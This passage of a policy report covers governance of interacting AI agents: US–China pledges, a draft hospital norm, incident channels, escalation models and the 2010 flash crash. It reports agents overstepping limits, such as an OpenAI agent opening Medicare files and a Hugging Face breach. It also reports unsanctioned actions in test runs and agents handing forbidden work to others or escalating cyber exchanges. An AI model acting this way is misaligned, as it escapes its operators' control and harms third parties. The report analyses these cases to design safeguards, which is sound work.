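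Brazil, China and India voted in favour. The 57 states that opposed the draft should not be counted as opponents of AI governance, because much of the opposition concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before it had properly begun. Canada described its objections, which Australia and New Zealand shared, as mainly procedural.

The draft explicitly excludes military use, so it would not cover the agents in SIPRI's cyber scenario. Separating the civilian and military tracks also makes little sense for agents, because the same model can order supplies for a port and probe a foreign navy's network. An encounter between one country's civilian agent and another's military agent does not clearly belong to either track. The scientific panel could still help by studying how civilian agents affect one another, and diplomats in the military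 talks could use its findings without changing anyone's mandate.

### What leaders have pledged

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the pledge. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a SIPRI paper, cites the Chinese foreign ministry's account of it. The paper also cites the 2024 REAIM blueprint and a 2022 working paper by France, the UK and the United States on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states.

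The Lima pledge is clear but covers only the final decision. Before a president decides, agents might have assessed the warnings, drafted the options and spent hours responding to the other side's agents. According to a United Nations press release, the First Committee took up part of this wider problem in 2025, in a text on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the evidence for it is thinner. It comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described the understanding on television the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation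 should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker because it would allow AI to carry out minor operations alone.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted words do not mention military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's version in these accounts, so other governments should treat his version as a statement of American policy that China may share.

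Even at full strength, the pledge would do little to stop agents from escalating against each other. Suppose each side's agent responds to the other with an action 10% more severe than the last. After 25 responses, the actions would be about eleven times as severe as at the start (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8), although no single step would look like the launch of a major operation. The word "involved" is also weak, since it covers an officer who approves a month-long cyber campaign on the first day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

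The United States and China could make the pledge useful by writing it down and defining "major" by cumulative effect. For example, it could require a human to approve any agent's first action against a foreign network, and to approve again once the combined effects exceed those the first approval covered. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open an incident channel, so they already have a forum for negotiating these terms.

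### The American and Chinese cases

The main military powers have treated these texts very differently, and their positions have changed over time.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
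| Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| First Committee text on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |
| Second Committee text on civilian AI, 2026 | Objected | In favour | Introduced it |

According to CNews, the American representative at a Security Council meeting in September 2026 opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations. Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent argued that American laboratories' technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers already use.

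A serious argument for this position is that when nobody can verify compliance with a rule, states that break it gain an advantage over those that obey it, and a democracy with a free press will find it harder to cheat in secret. UN forums that require consensus also let one state block all the others. At the November review conference, Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Some states in the Geneva talks add that existing law is enough to deal with autonomous weapons.

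China argued the opposite at the September meeting, calling for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said the contrary position would serve some major powers' attempt to preserve their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Xi urged human control of AI at the White House that month, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

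Interaction risk strengthens China's case in one respect: although a technological lead protects a country from being outmatched, its own agents can still help create a spiral that no country can fix alone. However, China's record on specific texts is less cooperative than its speeches. It did not endorse the REAIM blueprint, abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025, and wants to keep the word "lethal" in the Geneva definition. Liao told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A country that is behind also gains more from limits on the leader than the leader does.

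The American and Chinese positions both leave room for a narrow agreement between the two countries. The United States objects mainly to international bodies with authority over AI, and Trump was apparently willing to exchange a promise directly with Xi. China recommends a form of human control to others, so it would find it hard to refuse to commit to it in writing. The most realistic route is therefore a short reciprocal agreement between the two, which other states could join later. However, states that had no part in writing it would have less reason to follow it, and some of them will also deploy agents.

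Russia is a harder case. It promotes UN governance of civilian AI but, as 72news.ru reports, sees no reason for further limits on military AI. States should not make a first norm on agents depend on Russian consent.

### A draft norm on hospitals

Hospitals are a good subject for a first norm because almost no government defends attacking them. The Geneva Conventions already protect them in war, and UN experts in 2021 stressed the importance of protecting healthcare when they explained the cyber norms. A simple draft might read: *States should not use AI agents to attack hospitals.*

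This wording fails when an agent harms a hospital indirectly. Suppose a state tells an agent to disrupt an enemy's military supplies. The agent finds that the easiest route is through a cloud provider that a hospital also uses, and the hospital loses access to its patients' records. The state has kept its promise because it did not use the agent to attack a hospital.

The next draft could depend on effects instead: *States should not conduct or support operations by AI agents that disrupt medical care, whether or not they intend the disruption.* This wording covers the cloud provider, but it requires the agent to recognise medical systems. If an agent recognises them 99% of the time and reaches 500 during a campaign, it will miss about five.

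The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem that would mark protected computer systems, much as a red cross marks a hospital building. An agent could check for the emblem before acting, which is simpler than judging whether a system is protected. But criminals could use the emblem to find hospitals, and an armed force could put it on a military server. Under the laws of war, a hospital can also lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy, though generally only after a warning. The norm should require an agent to stop and let a person decide whether a hospital has lost its protection.

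Interaction between agents creates another loophole. For example, a foreign agent might reach a hospital, find the emblem and stop, but the hospital's defensive agent has already detected it and breaks into the network it came from. The foreign agent treats this as an attack and resumes its operation. Each government can then claim that its agent only responded to the other. The UN's norm on computer emergency response teams offers a model, because under it states should neither harm another state's teams nor use their own for malicious international activity. A hospital norm likewise needs to protect hospitals and prevent states from using hospitals' agents for such activity.

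Agents also delegate. A state's agent could obey the rule and hand the forbidden work to an agent that has never received it. A fuller draft would cover this as well:

> States should not conduct or support operations by AI agents that disrupt medical care, whether or not they intend the disruption. They should configure their agents to stop on encountering a marked medical system, and to pass this rule to any agent they give work to. Only a human may authorise an exception that international law allows. States should not launch operations from medical networks, or let the agents that defend those networks act outside them.

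Engineers could test most of this. A sandbox host could place marked systems in an agent's path, give it a reason to ignore the markings, and record how often it stops and whether the agents it delegates to also stop.

The largest remaining loophole is espionage. The draft bans only disruption, so an agent may still enter a hospital's network to read a general's medical records, and the same access would let it disrupt the hospital later. The hospital cannot tell whether the intruder intends to spy or disrupt, and it has little time to find out. Microsoft's Frederick Humphries told the Security Council that the median time between discovering a security weakness and having a working attack is now under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes. A cautious hospital might therefore shut down its systems, and patients would suffer from an operation that the norm allows.

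States could close this loophole by forbidding agents to enter medical networks at all. That rule would be shorter and easier to build into a filter, because the agent would not need to predict the effects of its actions. But it would deprive intelligence agencies of a source of information, so they would probably press their governments to accept only the weaker rule.

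## Building confidence: transparency, notification and incident channels

A hospital that finds a foreign AI agent in its network would have less reason to panic if the agent's government quickly explained what had happened. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) give governments ways to offer and request such explanations.

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) change what governments believe about each other without changing what weapons they hold. Two states that both want to avoid a war can still start one if each mistakes the other's accident or precaution for an attack. To reduce this risk, governments can give notice of their activities, keep hotlines open, publish how they use a technology, or accept rules of behaviour that make their actions easier to interpret. Rivals have found CBMs useful because they don't require the two sides to trust each other. CBMs do little to stop a government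 that has already decided to attack.

A government's explanation of an incident helps only if that government knows what happened and the other side has some reason to believe it. Unlike a navy, which knows roughly where its ships are, a government may not know where its companies' agents are.

### What the navies agreed in 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and pilots flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement five years later.

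The agreement requires captains to keep clear of the other side's ships and to announce their manoeuvres with recognised signals. They may not simulate attacks, for instance by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Each side warns the other, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés, and delegations meet every year to review incidents.

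The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or allow inspections. It worked partly because a captain could see the other ship's flag, judge its distance and know that a collision might sink both ships. An AI agent inside a network, by contrast, may show no sign of who sent it, and its operator is in no physical danger. The agreement also did little about submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep hidden. Operators of military and intelligence AI agents would generally want to keep them hidden too.

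The United States and China have a similar naval arrangement. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their navies met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. At the second meeting, they reviewed a year's experience with their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. The two countries have no comparable rules for AI agents.

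### From ships to software

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted the naval model to AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, with rules for how autonomous military systems should behave when they meet. They also suggested marking autonomous systems, keeping them out of certain areas, and promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Most of these ideas suit drones and uncrewed ships better than programs running on rented servers.

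Two years later, Sarah Shoker and colleagues turned to general-purpose AI models in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (2023). The workshop, which OpenAI organised with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed six measures:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published documents that describe a model's abilities and limits
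- labels that show where AI-generated content came from
- joint attempts to break models, and joint crisis exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

AI companies would have to carry out much of this list themselves, whereas navies and foreign ministries ran the Cold War measures. This makes the proceedings a better starting point for agents, because a company will often be the first to learn that its agent has done something wrong. But the participants considered models in general, so they did not work out what a government should do when two countries' agents provoke each other.

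The table shows how well the older measures carry over to agents.

| Measure | What it relies on in its older form | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline or incident channel | Officials who know what their forces did | Good, if officials can find out what the agents did |
| Regular review meetings | Shared evidence about incidents | Good, with activity logs as the evidence |
| Advance notice | Activities that a state is willing to reveal | Good for risky tests, useless for covert operations |
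| Thresholds based on size | Troops that observers can count | Poor |
| Safe distances | Positions that both sides can measure | Poor; a list of forbidden networks is the nearest equivalent |
| Visible markings | Flags, lights and hull numbers | Partial, through agent identifiers |
| Observers | Manoeuvres that outsiders can watch | Partial, through shared tests in a sandbox |

The problem is clearest with thresholds based on size. Under the Helsinki Final Act, states gave at least 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. Moving that many soldiers takes weeks and is hard to hide, so the number was a reasonable guide to the danger. An operator can start thousands of copies of an agent in minutes. Most of them may do harmless work such as sorting invoices, and a single agent with access to a power station deserves more attention than all of them.

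Advance notice of tests is promising. A laboratory that plans to test agents' cyber skills with open internet access could tell other countries' emergency response teams when the test will run and whom to call. If strange traffic then arrived, a victim could find out within minutes whether the test caused it. The laboratory could confirm or deny an internet address when another team asks, but it should not publish the addresses its agents will use, because an attacker could imitate them during the test.

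### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at their summit in California the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their access to technology. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

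The subject returned when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Ten days after the visit, Fudan University (2026) published an analysis crediting the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. American specialists were more cautious. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, examines what its introduction calls the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

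The next talks on AI took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry describes them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks.

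Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this text alongside the version from China's State Council. The two are nearly identical, but the Chinese text refers to AI throughout and schedules the next exchange for November rather than by November.

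The difference in names could matter later because many researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. An official reading the American text in a few years might conclude that the channel excludes ordinary agents. The governments should define "incident" in a signed annex, in both languages, so that what the channel covers does not depend on the dialogue's name.

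In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

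The Shenzhen summit on 19 November does not appear to have settled how the channel would work. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published that day, says the details were still to come. In an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

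United Daily News reports that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round. As of early December, it is unclear from public reports whether it took place. The two governments have agreed to create the channel, but they have not publicly agreed on a threshold for using it, named the officials who would staff it or explained how the recipient should respond. Other governments should therefore not assume that it would work in a crisis.

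Treasury and trade officials can negotiate an agreement, but they do not run cyber operations and would have to find someone who does before answering an urgent question. Defence officials already have their own forum for such questions. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It also reports slow progress on a military memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

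The AI channel would work better if each side ran it through a civilian technical office that is open day and night and has a direct line to its own country's military cyber command. Moving the channel to the defence ministries would not solve the problem, because most incidents so far have involved companies.

### A notification procedure

The two governments could fill the gaps with a seven-step procedure. The time limits in the table are suggestions, and a first exercise would probably show that some need changing.

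| Step | Who acts | What they do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent's operator | Checks logs and outgoing traffic for contact with outside systems | Every day |
| Company report | The operator | Stops the agent, preserves the logs and informs its own government | 24 hours after suspecting an incident |
| National assessment | A technical office | Finds out which systems the agent reached and whether it is still active | 24 hours |
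| Threshold | The same office | Chooses an urgent message, a routine one or none | Within the same 24 hours |
| Message | The duty desk | Sends a standard form to the other country | 1 hour |
| Reply | The other country's duty desk | Acknowledges the message, then answers it | 2 hours, then 3 days |
| Closure | Both offices | Write a joint account or record where they disagree | 30 days |

If everyone meets these limits, the other government receives a message within about three days of the incident. It can also start the procedure itself by asking a question, which is useful when the victim notices the agent before the agent's operator does.

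Companies will hesitate to report incidents that could embarrass them or lead to fines. In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Governments could partly solve the problem by giving AI companies similar protection for prompt and honest reports, but they should not protect companies that hide or repeat an incident.

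The threshold is the hardest part to negotiate. A threshold based on harm, such as deaths or financial losses, is easy to justify but would miss an agent that has entered a power station's network and not yet damaged anything. Intent is a poor basis because no government would admit to it. Unauthorised access is easier to establish from logs. A sensible rule would require an urgent message whenever an agent enters a government, military, medical or critical-infrastructure system in the other country without permission, or whenever its operator cannot stop it. Less serious cases could go into a monthly list.

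The message itself can be short:

> An AI agent operated by a company in our jurisdiction entered the system named below without permission. Our government did not order this. The company stopped the agent at the time given below and has kept its logs. We do not yet know whether the agent copied or changed any data. It exchanged messages with the agents listed below. Please confirm receipt, preserve your own logs and tell us if you see further activity.

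A form for ordinary cyber incidents would lack the list of other agents. Suppose the intruding agent provoked a defensive agent, which then broke into a third network. Neither government could reconstruct this from its own logs, and the government receiving the notification might not know that its own agent was involved. With the list, it would know where to look. Talks between officials achieve little if their agents are still fighting, so the receiving government should then stop its agent while people compare the records.

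This procedure covers agents that exceed their instructions, not espionage, because a government that sent an agent to steal secrets will not announce it. If the technical office discovers that a supposed accident was an operation by its own country's intelligence service, it should send nothing, because a single false message, if the recipient exposed it, would discredit the true ones.

### The Medicare case

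On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. Under the procedure above, it would have known by about 21 June.

The Medicare case would meet the proposed threshold because the agent entered a government medical system. It might not meet a threshold based on harm, since opening a file does not necessarily injure anyone. California's law on advanced AI, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it defines those incidents largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare access would probably not qualify.

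The delay arose in the first two steps, detection and the company's report, before any diplomatic step could begin. Australia had no report to assess for 84 days, so even an instant hotline would have saved no time. The dates alone do not show how long OpenAI took to notice the access or how long it then took to report it.

On 20 July, 32 days after the agent opened the Medicare files, OpenAI realised that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face breach. For the remaining 52 days of the delay, more than 60% of the total, it therefore had a strong reason to search its older logs for other intrusions.

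Legal deadlines for reporting usually start when a company discovers an incident. A company that rarely checks its logs can meet every deadline and still leave a foreign government uninformed for months. Rules should require operators to search for incidents as well as report them. After one serious breach, operators should also have to search the logs of similar agents within a fixed period, such as two weeks. This supports Abiri's view that Washington and Beijing should discuss developers' duties, because without such duties the two governments will often have no timely information to share through the incident channel.

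The case also shows the limits of a bilateral channel. Australia is an American ally and has many ways to reach Washington, but it is not a party to Washington's agreement with China. A small state with fewer contacts could wait even longer.

### States outside the channel

The UN already has part of what these states need. Its Global Points of Contact Directory, which began operating in May 2024, lists diplomatic and technical officials whom other governments can contact about serious cyber incidents. States could use it for agents without negotiating a new agreement, by adding a standard form like the one above and naming someone who understands AI systems. But the directory doesn't oblige governments to contact each other, or companies to tell their governments anything.

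The UN secretary-general's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters is due to work on CBMs in 2026 and 2027. The board can only give advice, but it could draft a common form and a list of terms for states outside the US–China talks to adopt. Its draft should cover incidents that begin with a company, because many traditional CBMs are designed for incidents caused by armed forces.

UNIDIR could also run an exercise in Geneva in which two teams of officials each receive half of the logs from a simulated encounter between agents and use the form to try to agree on what happened. If they could not agree under calm conditions, they would be unlikely to do so in a crisis.

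### False alarms, leaks, lies and unanswered calls

A channel that carries too many warnings may become useless because officials stop reading them. This concern is realistic because the UK AI Security Institute found at least one unsanctioned action in about 8% of its test runs. Suppose companies report 200 suspected incidents a month, of which five are serious. If the technical office passes on 90% of the serious cases and 10% of the others, it will send 24 messages a month, and fewer than one in five will concern a serious case. A stricter office that passes on 80% of the serious cases and 1% of the others will send about six, and two in three will concern a serious case.

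The stricter office misses one more serious case every two months. The monthly list partly makes up for this, because the other government still sees the cases that did not qualify as urgent and can ask about any that worry it. Officials should set the urgent threshold high at first and lower it once they know how many messages they can handle.

Another objection is that a notification can reveal security weaknesses. If one government explains how its agent entered a hospital's systems, the recipient learns how to enter other hospitals that use the same software, what that government's agents can do and how closely that government monitors them. But the urgent message only needs to identify the affected system, the time and the agent's status. The government can send technical details to the software's maker first, so that the maker can fix the flaw before either government describes it in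 writing. Intelligence agencies may still resist, because they sometimes want to keep a flaw secret for their own use.

Deception is a more serious difficulty. A government that attacks on purpose can use the channel to claim an accident. Suppose the victim of an intrusion thinks there is a 60% chance that it was deliberate. If it was an accident, the other government says so in 90% of cases. If it was deliberate, the other government falsely claims an accident in 30% of cases. By Bayes' rule, receiving the message lowers the chance that the intrusion was deliberate to

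0.6 × 0.3 ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 33%.

Silence raises it to 91%. The channel is therefore useful even though some of the messages are lies.

The result changes if honest governments are slow to learn what their companies' agents have done. Suppose they learn of only 20% of accidents in time to send a message, while liars, who already know what happened, still send one in 30% of deliberate attacks. A message then raises the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 60% to 69%. A channel that opens before companies can detect their own incidents could make an honest explanation look suspicious.

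The sender can make its message more credible by including something the recipient can check. For instance, it could announce the exact minute it will stop the agent, and the recipient could watch whether the traffic ends then. This would show that the sender can stop the agent, but not that the sender never ordered the intrusion. Matching extracts from both sides' logs would be better evidence. A record of honesty in small incidents also helps, but it does not guarantee honesty in a major crisis, as Claude's unreliable signals in Payne's simulations showed.

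Finally, the other side may not answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Because refusing a minister's call is a political gesture, an incident channel is more likely to work if it connects duty officers whose job is to confirm receipt and pass on facts.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers on this principle in the late 1980s. Their staff exchanged routine notifications about missiles and inspections, so the link between them stayed in use when relations were poor. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the same link for cyber incidents, and American officials used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. Russia received the message, but it is hard to show that the warning changed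 what Russia did.

The US–China channel could copy the routine. The monthly lists would give both desks regular work, and a daily test message would reveal a broken line before anyone needed it. If a desk failed to acknowledge an urgent message within two hours, the sender would resend it through the embassy and the military crisis line. Either government could still ignore all three messages, but the sender would then know the silence was deliberate.

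## Keeping exchanges between agents from escalating

A message that takes an hour to reach another government cannot stop an exchange that agents finish in minutes. So limits have to be built into the agents' permissions and the software around them before the exchange starts.

### How two cyber agents escalate

In SIPRI's case, one state's offensive agent aims to get into a foreign network, and another state's defensive agent aims to keep intruders out. Suppose the offensive agent tries one known weakness, and the defensive agent blocks the address it came from. The offensive agent tries again from fifty addresses at once and gets in, so it learns that broader attacks work better. The defensive agent cannot block addresses fast enough, so it breaks into the server that coordinates the attack. The attack stops, and the defensive agent learns that striking back works better than blocking.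 The offensive agent then returns with several spare servers and disables the network's monitoring tools first.

When two governments' agents escalate an exchange, each step serves the goal that a government gave its agent. Neither goal includes limiting damage to the other side or reducing the chance of war, so neither agent has a reason to stop.

This learning can happen during an operation, when an agent reviews what it has tried and changes tactics within seconds, or between operations, when a developer trains a new version on records of what succeeded. People have time to penalise aggressive tactics when retraining an agent, but not while an operation is under way.

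Rickli and Knappe describe another effect that could contribute to escalation. In some conversations between agents, one abandons its assigned role and starts to mirror the other. A defensive agent that mirrored its attacker would be dangerous, but it is unclear whether this would happen in a cyber operation.

### A simple model of the spiral

Suppose the agents take turns responding to each other, with one response every 10 seconds, while the people in charge need 15 minutes (900 seconds) to understand the situation and decide what to do. The agents make 900 ÷ 10 = 90 responses in that time. If each response is 10% stronger than the last, the intensity grows by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300.

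A mandatory pause after 10 rounds would limit growth to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6-fold, while people decide. A rule that no response may be stronger than the last would prevent growth. The table compares these rules with two others and shows what happens if only one side adopts them.

| Rule | Growth after 15 minutes if both sides adopt it | Growth if only one side does |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5,300-fold | Not applicable |
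| Pause after 10 rounds | 2.6-fold | 2.6- to 2.9-fold |
| Wait a minute before each response | 4.2-fold | 11-fold |
| Never exceed five times the starting level | 5-fold | 5.5-fold |
| Never respond more strongly than the last action | None | 73-fold |

The encouraging results in the last column assume that the unrestrained side waits its turn and bases each action on the other side's last one. An attacker with its own plan may do neither, in which case the defender's restraint would not slow the attack.

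The results also depend heavily on the growth rate, which nobody has measured for real cyber agents. At 5% per response, the intensity grows about 81-fold in 90 rounds. At 20%, it grows more than 13 million-fold, which is impossible in practice because agents would run out of weaknesses to exploit. The model is useful for comparing rules but not for forecasting a conflict. It also reduces severity to a single number and leaves out hidden actions, third parties and the possibility that agents learn restraint. The 15-minute figure may be optimistic, since Rickli and Knappe put traditional military decision cycles at 24 to 72 hours.

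Exchanges can escalate even when each agent tries only to match the other side's last action, because it has to estimate how severe that action was. If both agents follow this rule but overestimate each action by 5%, the intensity grows 81-fold over 90 rounds. A safer rule would cap each response at 90% of the agent's estimate. With the same 5% error, each response would be at most 94.5% as strong as the last, and after 90 rounds the intensity would be below 1% of its starting level.

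A pause also achieves little if people approve whatever comes next. If they let the agents continue unchanged after every 10 rounds, the exchange reaches the same 5,300-fold level after about two and a quarter hours. The agents should therefore stay stopped by default until a person gives a reason to resume.

### The flash crash of 2010

A spiral between automated systems has already happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

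Investors were already nervous about European debt that day. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

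High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell extremely quickly, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold large positions, so from 2:41 they sold aggressively. Their trading raised the total volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and increased their combined holdings by only about 200. By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

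At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and that the exchange then reopened with an auction. Duffy (2010) of CME Group, the exchange's owner, told the US Senate that the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The fund's program continued to sell until about 2:51, so the market recovered from the spiral while the program that helped start it was still running.

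Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had their own circuit breakers, which stopped their programs when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the data was wrong or they had missed news of a catastrophe. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' starting prices, and the exchanges later agreed to cancel those trades.

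SIPRI says the crash cost about $1 trillion, but Rickli and Knappe point out that the loss was temporary. The main indices ended the day about 3% down.

*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the futures regulator's commissioners, concluded that no single culprit was to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A regulator watching only those firms for unusual behaviour might have missed the problem. The fund's role is disputed. Nanex, a market-data company, argues that none of the fund's orders were for immediate execution, but another study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half were.

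Regulators responded by improving the rules for halting trading. The existing market-wide circuit breakers, which dated from 1988 and required a fall of at least 10%, had not tripped during the crash, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The SEC first added circuit breakers for individual shares, but mistaken trades could set these off. *'Limit Up-Limit Down' Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, 2012) reports that the SEC approved a replacement, called "limit up-limit down", on 31 May 2012. This system blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price does not return to the band. The SEC scheduled its first phase for 8 April 2013.

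The SEC also lowered the market-wide thresholds to 7, 13 and 20% and shortened most halts to 15 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The 7% threshold would probably have halted trading in 2010, when the main indices fell more than 9% below the previous day's close. Regulators also wanted orders checked before they reached the market. The TRADE's *Safety first as SEC reaches circuit-breaker end-game* describes a ban on "naked" access, which had let traders send unfiltered orders to exchanges.

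### How far the comparison holds

Like SIPRI's agents, the fund's program reacted to activity it had helped create. But all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could halt it for everyone at once, and regulators could impose rules on every trader. Rival states have no shared venue for their cyber operations and no regulator above them.

The market for individual shares is a closer comparison, because trading was spread across many venues and each firm paused independently. These pauses made the crash worse by removing buyers. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to adopt uniform price limits and brief pauses across markets. It had an interest in promoting a safeguard it already used, but the contrast between the two markets supports its case.

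A state can still stop its agents' attacks unilaterally, as long as it keeps basic defences running. The firms' withdrawal in 2010 did harm because the market depended on them. Halting a defensive agent could be dangerous for the same reason, since a hospital may depend on it to filter its traffic. The targets of an offensive agent do not depend on it, so stopping it would not cause this kind of harm.

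A pause of a few seconds is unlikely to be enough for cyber agents. When stock trading paused, investors had some idea of what the shares were worth, so they had time to see bargains and return. Nothing comparable would bring an exchange between cyber agents back to normal, so people would have to decide what to do during the pause. They also couldn't undo the damage afterwards, as stock exchanges did by cancelling trades.

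### Tools for limiting an exchange

Action limits set a ceiling on what an agent may do, however strong the provocation. Least-privilege permissions are one way to do this, since a defensive agent without tools for entering other networks cannot strike back. In the model, a ceiling of five times the starting level takes effect after 17 responses, or just under three minutes. Any state can adopt action limits alone. They are the best place to start because they require no judgement from the agent. Their weakness is that "five times" has no obvious meaning in a real network, so officials would have to write the ceiling as a list of permitted actions.

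Protected targets are systems that an agent may not touch, such as hospitals and the controls of power stations. A state can build a private list of them into its agents' filters without waiting for anyone else, but to protect its own hospitals, it needs other states to put them off limits to their agents.

Human authorisation works best when the agent stops at the threshold and waits for approval. If it kept fighting while it waited, the intensity of the exchange would double about every 73 seconds in the model. A duty officer could authorise a first action against a named foreign network for up to an hour. Anything that might affect critical infrastructure or military command would need a minister or senior commander. A request that nobody answered in time would be treated as refused.

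Approval can still become a formality when agents produce decisions faster than people can examine them. Rickli and Knappe cite reports that the US military used Palantir's Maven system, which includes Anthropic's Claude, to help select targets in its war against Iran. The military struck about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, so an officer reviewing them one by one would have had about 86 seconds for each. Several officers can share the work, but they need a way to see the combined effect. Rickli and Knappe also warn that people who rely on agents may lose the skills they need to take back control.

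Rate limits reduce the number of actions an agent can take in a given time. If two agents must each wait a minute before responding, they can exchange at most 15 responses in 15 minutes. A state can impose rate limits on its offensive agents alone, but it should exempt simple defences such as blocking an address. Rate limits do not control the severity of an action, and a single command can wipe thousands of computers, so they are useful mainly in combination with action limits.

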